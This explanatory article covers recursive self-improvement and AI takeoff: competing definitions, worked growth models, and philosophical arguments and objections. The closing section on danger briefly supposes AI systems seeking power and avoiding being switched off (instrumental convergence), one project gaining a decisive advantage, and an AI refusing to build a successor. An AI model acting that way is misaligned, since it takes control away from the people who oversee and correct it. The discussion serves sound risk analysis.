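# Recursive self-improvement in AI takeoff arguments, and how it differs from ordinary software failure

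## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do research that helps produce more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to producing the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase from 2001 onwards and may have coined it.

Laboratories already run part of the loop. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This delegation is called AI research automation. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the record of an expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that specialists disagree about how far it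 will go. Some writers think recursive self-improvement began years ago and others think it has not begun, often because they define it differently.

### The vocabulary of AI training

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs them. Developers train the model by giving it data, starting with a vast body of text in pretraining, and gradually adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. In later stages, they fine-tune it for particular kinds of work. They also build a harness, the software that supplies the finished model with tools, files and instructions.

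All of this takes compute, meaning processing power. A laboratory uses compute to train models, to test ideas in experiments before a full training run, and to run finished models, which is called inference. Inference matters here because each AI researcher is a model, so a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers at once.

Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better methods made it about 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Capability, meaning what a model can do, has no settled measure. Two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many tests into one number, and the "time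 horizon" of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes its later input, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even this loop moves in steps. If the microphone is 30 metres from the speaker, the volume rises in steps that each last about a tenth of a second. Ord calls the time for one circuit the generation time. In AI research it varies enormously. An AI might redesign its own harness in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

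Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quoted definitions since 1965, includes a well-known economic test by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Takeoff is therefore an outcome, and recursive self-improvement is a mechanism that might produce it. A surge of spending on chips could cause a fast takeoff with little recursive self-improvement, and AI could also improve itself recursively for years without a fast takeoff.

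An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord uses it more broadly, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. On his view, if the equations reach infinity at some date, the model must stop matching reality before then.

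### Three definitions in use

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to cover research in which humans still do almost all of the work, research in which AI does all of it, and everything in between. The term applies whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. The result can be explosive growth, a one-off increase in the speed of progress, or a burst of gains that soon fizzles out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for some time. Ord's early examples include the use of AI in 2016 to find better methods of training neural networks.

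In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use a much stricter definition. They reserve the term for an AI system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and add that "we are not there yet". AISI also ties the term to full automation, with no human intervention. This definition depends on who does the work, not how fast, so an AI that took ten years to build a slightly better successor entirely alone would qualify.

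Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. If it means a technology that contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They instead study self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. In their basic model, acceleration is self-sustaining if, with outside inputs held fixed, the annual percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency increases as efficiency rises.

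Others use the term in related ways. METR (2026), a research note by two of that paper's authors, lists the technologist Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Clark elsewhere distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories starts to compound.

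Whether recursive self-improvement had begun by the autumn of 2026 depends on the definition. It plainly had by Ord's definition, but not by Favaro and Clark's. Self-sustaining acceleration probably had not begun either, based on a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that it would require each extra point on the Epoch index, which is the gap between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since early 2025, and they think it is rising.

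### Why full automation and acceleration can come apart

Discoveries tend to get harder to make, so machines that can design better machines need not set off an explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose a laboratory replaces all its researchers with AI on a fixed stock of chips and doubles its efficiency in the first year, so that it can now run twice as many AI researchers. Even though its research is fully automated, its pace depends on how much work the next doubling takes. If the second doubling takes three times as much work as the first, it will need eighteen months, and progress slows down. If it takes twice as much, it will need another year, and growth is steady. The pace picks up only if the second doubling takes less than twice as much work. At one and a half times the work, for example, it arrives in nine months.

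Scarce inputs can have the same effect. A million AI researchers with no spare chips for experiments will spend much of their time waiting for results. Automation can also arrive while machines are still worse at the job than the people they replace. Cunningham records that Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without humans, and "supremacy" for the much later point at which removing the humans would raise output. A laboratory that dismissed its staff at adequacy would slow itself down.

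Speed also differs from acceleration. Ord considers a case in which AI's only effect is to make research ten times faster. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, which Ord regards as dangerous, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

Acceleration can start while people are still doing some of the work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much a better AI boosts later research with how much harder progress becomes once that improvement has been made. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the boost is larger, and fade if the added difficulty is larger. Neither quantity depends on how many humans remain involved. Researchers who check and adopt AI-written work efficiently can carry most of the boost through to the next model, whereas a highly autonomous workflow can lose it by producing outputs that fail testing.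 In Burtsev's model, a loop that has just crossed the threshold from fading to growing gains looks much like ordinary progress for a while. Progress can also be fast well below the threshold, if enough money and talent go in.

Anthropic is a real example of a speed-up without full automation. In a report Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the pace to keep rising with Anthropic's staff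 and chips held constant.

### What the loop is not

Most current authors use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something broader than a single program rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, so "auto-improvement" would do as well. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. The easy kind is enough for takeoff arguments. Burtsev extends the loop to the whole research system, including people and chips. In that model, a group of laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold together even when none of them would cross it alone.

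Self-modification is common and mostly unremarkable. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes it from self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates these distinctions with examples. A polymorphic virus changes its own code to escape detection but doesn't get better at anything. Neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best, produces improvement, but the search procedure doesn't change and the returns diminish. Strong recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at improving, and according to the 2026 paper, no deployed system has convincingly done so.

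Self-replication produces more copies of a model, each exactly as capable as the original, while self-improvement makes the model more capable. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, whom Cunningham quotes, use this distinction to separate automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from automating research, which lets them improve themselves. In AI research, replication can also lead to improvement, since a thousand copies of a good AI researcher may find an improvement that one copy would have missed.

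Ordinary automation hands a task to a machine without making the machine better at taking over further tasks. Software that processes invoices, for example, does not produce better invoice software. The distinction is easier to miss when the task is AI research, because every increase in the machines' share of the work looks like recursive self-improvement. By Favaro and Clark's count, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase by May 2026. That figure measures automation, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each cycle adds to the capacity for the next.

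### Four hard cases

The first three cases below need not involve AI, which is enough for all three definitions, read strictly, to exclude them. The cases are more instructive if one ignores the word "AI" in the definitions and looks at the structure.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement disagree about a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile its own source code. If it is good at optimising programs, the new copy runs faster than the old one. Compiling the same source again with the new copy normally produces the same program, because the translation rules have not changed. Ord's definition includes this case because the program takes its own files and improves them, even though the gains stop after one round. Favaro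 and Clark's definition excludes it because people devise the rules for every new version. The process also lacks self-sustaining acceleration, since it stops after one pass. The compiler fails Yampolskiy's test as well, because it works faster but is no better at finding optimisations.

**A database that tunes itself** watches the queries that arrive and adjusts its own memory settings and indexes to answer them sooner. The queries speed up, but the part that does the tuning stays the same, so there is no loop and the database doesn't meet even Ord's definition. If the tuner stored its trial results in the database it was tuning, each improvement would also make the tuner a little quicker, and the database could then meet Ord's definition. It still wouldn't meet the other two, because people wrote the tuner and will write its replacement, and because the settings have a best value beyond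 which nothing is left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same limit in AI work, where low-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve only by a factor of two.

For decades, engineers have designed each generation of processors with software that runs on the previous one, which is a true feedback loop. It meets Ord's definition once AI does some of the designing, and Ord lists better chip designs among the possible loops. It does not meet Favaro and Clark's definition as long as engineers direct the work. Steady progress in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has required an ever larger research effort, so the loop has not been a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their basic model, so more chips count there as outside help. In a fuller version, AI earns money that pays for more chips, and growth in compute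 becomes part of the loop.

**A model that helps debug a training run.** At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Favaro and Clark report that in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The episode easily meets Ord's definition, whether the jobs were training Claude's successor or some other model. It doesn't meet Favaro and Clark's, because an engineer chose the problem and people were directing the research. A single repair also doesn't show that acceleration is self-sustaining. For that, the days saved would have to bring a better model sooner, and that model would have to save enough further work to outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

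## The argument from self-improvement to rapid takeoff

A loop between AI and AI research could fizzle out, run steadily or accelerate, so the loop alone does not imply a rapid takeoff. The argument for one needs further premises. Writers have put it in different ways since 1965, but in outline it goes like this:

1. AI systems can do AI research as well as human researchers.
2. Such systems can build AI that is better than they are, including at AI research.
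3. Their successors can repeat the step.
4. The gains do not shrink too quickly from one cycle to the next.
5. No other input, such as chips, data or energy, holds the process back.
6. Each cycle is short.

Therefore, AI will become far more capable than people within a short time.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that AI will become much more capable, and premise 6 supports the claim that this will happen fast. Premise 5 is relevant to both claims, because a missing input can stop the process or slow it to the rate at which more of the input arrives.

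Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, and an AI counts as superintelligent once it is a hundred times as capable as its human designers. Starting from human level, that takes 49 generations, or about a century at two years per generation and about four years at one month per generation. But the gain might halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, a possibility the philosopher David Chalmers raises in *The Singularity* (2010). Capability would then level off about 21% above where it started, however short the generations are.

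### Four versions of the argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, so the improvement would repeat. But in the famous passage that makes this argument, Good doesn't argue that the gains would stay as large from one cycle to the next, or estimate how long a cycle would take.

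Chalmers restructured Good's argument so that critics would have to choose a step to reject. He defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long (within centuries), AI+ soon after (within decades), and AI++ soon after that. The step from AI+ to AI++ could therefore take thirty years and still fit his conclusion.

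Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by induction. If each system in a series, starting with the first AI+, can create a successor that surpasses it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ surpassed its own creator, the series eventually reaches AI++. To show that each system can do this, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis: whenever systems become more intelligent, they become at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption, and shows how to weaken it. The thesis has to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. It could also be about programming ability instead of intelligence, if better programmers can create still better programmers, and if other abilities that people care about improve along with programming.

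Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as a government ban on the research or an AI's refusal to build a successor. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the systems lacked the capacity. Chalmers thinks that if no intelligence explosion happens, the most likely reason is motivational. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

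In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the argument in terms of a rate. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the equation as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion requires a lot of optimisation power during a long period of low recalcitrance.

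How fast a machine's intelligence, I, grows depends largely on how recalcitrance changes. If design effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change of I is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic, so I would become infinite at a finite time.

In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if people keep up a constant effort that would by itself double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and if the machine begins by contributing as much as they do. The rate of change is kI(1 + I), where I is intelligence, starting at 1, and k is (ln 2)/18 per month. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if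 it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years, and he considers it highly likely that takeoff will be either fast or moderate.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is what a mind gains by using its own thinking to improve minds. More computing power or better algorithms yield more cognitive work, and some of that work goes into producing faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky draws much of the evidence from human evolution, where a brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's came with vastly greater abilities. He had already argued in 2008 that a process using its own output as input will probably either fade or accelerate sharply, because only a narrow range of returns would give steady growth.

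### Matching human researchers and surpassing them

Chalmers has two main arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle have objected that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. If a machine designs a better training method, the method works whether or not the machine understands it.

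Premise 1 is only about AI research, so the argument for takeoff does not require AI to match human intelligence in every domain. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By 2026, AI agents were running experiments at leading laboratories, and much of the dispute had shifted to the later premises.

One remaining question about premise 1 is whether a thousand copies of an AI researcher are worth a thousand human researchers. *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and Kirk-Giannini's reply to sceptics such as Thorstad, treats them as roughly equivalent. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that human researchers differ in their ideas and training, while the copies are identical.

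Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. A company could duplicate Ava many times or hire the same number of new engineers. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and think of new ones, whereas the new hires would be less talented on average as the company worked through the pool of talent. The critic accepted that a few Avas would be useful, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". If so, each extra copy would add less than the one before, and the self-improvement loop would be weaker but would still operate.

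Whether an AI that matches human researchers can be improved to surpass them depends on how developers built it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation on its own does not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design something more intelligent. Chalmers replied that designers don't need that knowledge, because artificial evolution and machine learning can take a quite different route from human intelligence.

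François Chollet, another AI researcher, made a deeper objection to premise 2 in the 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argued that intelligence develops in a particular body and environment rather than in an isolated brain, and that most of what people can do depends on language, tools and knowledge their civilisation has built up over thousands of years. People with extremely high IQs seldom achieve anything extraordinary, which suggests to Chollet that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. By the same reasoning, if an AI redesigned its own "brain", its surroundings would soon limit what it could do.

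Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), had already answered a similar objection from earlier critics. If bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, developers can provide them, for example by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. This takes more resources, but the rest of the argument still holds. AI developers have already provided a good deal of human culture by training models on vast amounts of text. The reply is most convincing for AI research, most of which takes place on computers, and less so for fields in which researchers have to wait for patients to recover or crops to grow.

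### One system or many

Premise 3 does not specify who repeats the step. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and their exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that most technological progress comes from many small improvements, made by many people and firms who copy, buy and build on one another's work. He thought an AI project with one good idea would gain a modest lead and still rely on everyone else for most of what it used. He expected AI to speed up growth across the economy, and doubted that a single system would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

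Yudkowsky replied that AI systems might have little to trade. An improvement to one mind's design may be useless to a mind with a different design, and a system that can rewrite itself doesn't need to share what it finds. He added that humans had pulled far ahead of other apes without exchanging ideas with them.

Hanson's objection bears more on who takes off than on whether anyone does. Laboratories that learn from one another could still form a loop together, as they do in Burtsev's model, and world output could still double within a year. But no single system would necessarily end up far ahead of the others, which matters in arguments about danger.

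### Whether the gains hold up

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes the claim about growth. An intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. Fast growth often flattens out. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026.

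Thorstad argues that growth in ideas slows down because researchers find the easy ideas first, like people fishing in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

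Progress can still speed up as problems get harder, because each improvement also lets the same chips do more research. The automated laboratory in the earlier example speeds up even when its second doubling takes one and a half times as much work as its first. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity. The disagreement is then about which effect is larger, which the pond example alone doesn't show.

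Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis beyond one example. The gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer and the average human's did not. Thorstad has two good objections. The first is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. The second is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

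A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that tests the same premise. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains can only learn so much. A defender of Good has to show that designing AI is different in these respects. One relevant difference is that AI designers can change the learner itself, while teachers must work with the brains their pupils already have.

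Another difficulty is that the rate of growth depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that for almost any scale on which the argument works, there is another on which it fails, and requires only a scale that fits people's intuitive sense of intelligence.

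Thorstad doubts that intelligence keeps pace with computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. The chess example is weaker than it looks, though, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

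Counting research work instead of intelligence avoids this problem. The question is then whether the amount of useful research that AI can do for a given cost grows faster than the research gets harder. The answer would bear directly on the speed of progress, though it wouldn't show how many times more intelligent than a human the resulting AI would be.

Bostrom bases his case for falling recalcitrance partly on the history of computing. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, then each further unit of capacity must have become easier to gain. Thorstad replies that capacity is not intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. This decline is a serious problem for the hyperbolic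 model, which depends on progress becoming easier as machines improve. It matters less for the broader argument, because progress can accelerate even while it gets harder.

Bostrom also describes several ways machines might improve quickly. Engineers might simplify an emulated brain, train a system on much more data or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why any of them should lead all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom further suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. Thorstad thinks this just restates what advocates hope for.

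Chalmers also argues that even if AI design reaches a limit and machines can never be much more intelligent than people in quality, they could still be faster and far more numerous. A system that did in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in years would in practice be far more capable than any human group, whether or not it counted as more intelligent.

The objections matter more the further self-improvement has to go. At 10% a generation, a twofold improvement takes eight generations and a hundredfold improvement takes 49, so returns have to hold up for much longer in the second case. Thorstad accepts that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a later assessment of the philosophical criticisms, concludes that the most extreme takeoff scenarios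 are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety within a short time.

### Other inputs and the length of a cycle

Thorstad argues against premise 5 by comparing research to a computer program. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the program runs only ten times faster. Similarly, one slow task is enough to hold back the whole research process, which can include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity as well as thinking.

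Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature eventually slow or stop because resources are limited, but expects foreseeable supplies of energy to last for many generations of AI+. More intelligent systems would probably also find new ways of exploiting energy. This reasonably answers the worry that resources will run out, but not the worry about delay. A laboratory may have enough energy available for a thousand generations of AI and still have to wait years for a power station.

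Premise 6 has its own version of the argument, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, set it out in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short form in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once human-level AI takes over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, within which speed grows without limit.

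Chalmers stresses that this speedup is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming better designers, or the reverse. If each generation is both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the 49 generations in the earlier example would fit within the same four years.

The calculation assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chips or for a training run to finish, unless those also speed up. Physical limits would stop the doubling in any case, as Chalmers says, although they may be far above the human level.

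The argument needs a separate premise about timing, as another exchange with Hanson shows. Commenting on Chalmers's argument, Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce enormous intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and that the resulting gain of 90 points in 300 years would fall well short of AI++. Even exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years.

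### Why fast does not mean dangerous

The argument is about AI's capabilities, and its six premises don't establish what AI will try to do. Some people have expected a rapid takeoff and welcomed it. As Thorstad recounts, the young Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to hasten the singularity because he believed it would solve many of the world's worst problems. He later became one of the best-known proponents of the view that it could destroy humanity.

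Good also thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" (quoted in Gizmodo) to tell them how to keep it under control.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini set out three claims that one influential version of the argument that AI is dangerous has to establish: AI systems would seek power, they would succeed in getting it, and the result would be a catastrophe. A fast takeoff mainly affects the second claim.

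Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely on two further claims to explain why AI might seek power. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

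Chalmers connects the first of these claims to an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that reason does not determine what anyone values, and on that view an intelligence explosion could produce a machine with any values. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, the explosion might also make machines more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume, and he points out that a machine could be dangerous without having hostile values. If it valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, people could not count on surviving in the long run.

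Speed makes several dangers worse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that faster progress in AI capability would leave less time for safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's response. Larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A developer that was a few months ahead would also have a much bigger advantage. Bostrom argues that, in a fast or moderate takeoff, one project would probably gain a decisive advantage over the others. Hanson's view that progress would be widely shared matters most here, because it implies that any one system would have many capable rivals.

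Developers also have some choice about how fast self-improvement proceeds. Chalmers suggests they could give early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this far from foolproof, and notes that competition may push developers to ignore such constraints.

Advocates can argue that AI is dangerous without assuming a fast takeoff, but they then have more to prove. Thorstad argues that if powerful AI emerges slowly, its rivals have more time to compete with it and people have more time to learn about it and react. Advocates would have to explain how a less overwhelming system could still cause an existential catastrophe, which Thorstad regards as a much higher bar than causing a financial disaster or misfiring weapons. They would also have to explain why people should act now if the threat is distant. Davidson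 and Kirk-Giannini think less than this is enough to justify worry. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

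## When each improvement speeds up the next

Premise 4 of the takeoff argument is that the gains from self-improvement do not shrink too quickly from one cycle to the next. Economists have an equation that gives "too quickly" a precise meaning. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth, and several writers have since applied it to AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives it as

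rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The long-run outcome depends on the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

The exponent λ accounts for crowding among researchers, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work and all of them have to coordinate.

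The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as efficiency rises, an effect called "fishing out". The percentage growth rate of efficiency is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed team, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year if β is 0, but growth keeps slowing if β is above 0. If β is 0.4, for example, the growth rate falls by about 24% each time efficiency doubles. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially despite fishing out because it allowed the population to grow, and more people had more ideas.

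### The growth condition

AI could take the place of a growing population. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each as well as a human researcher. The amount of research labour is then the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This treats A as the efficiency of running models as well as of training them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expects the two to improve at roughly similar rates. Putting C × A in place of L gives

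rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, everything in front of the last term is constant, so the shape of the curve depends only on the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and the equation's solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

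The exponent p is above 1 whenever the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β.

The letter r causes some confusion because Ord uses it for the growth exponent p, while most of the literature uses it for λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1 but differ elsewhere. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

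Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In Jones's equation with a fixed team, the elasticity of progress with respect to efficiency is 1 − β. They report that studies of past software and AI progress estimate it to be below 1, so software does not accelerate on its own. Any acceleration must come from better AI supplying more research labour, which adds λ to the elasticity in the simple model above.

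### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory hands all its research to AI, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 0.87, so the second doubling takes about 10.4 months. If the two values are swapped, the factor is 1.15 and the second doubling takes about 13.8 months.

| Doubling | Months if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Months if λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
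|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 6th | 6.0 | 24.0 |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink and add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Efficiency has risen about a thousandfold by month 70 and a millionfold by month 87, and all the remaining doublings happen in the last six months. In the second case, there is no such limit, and a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years.

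Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Forethought considers a lab where AI already does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although this counts as a fizzle, the five doublings raise efficiency about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

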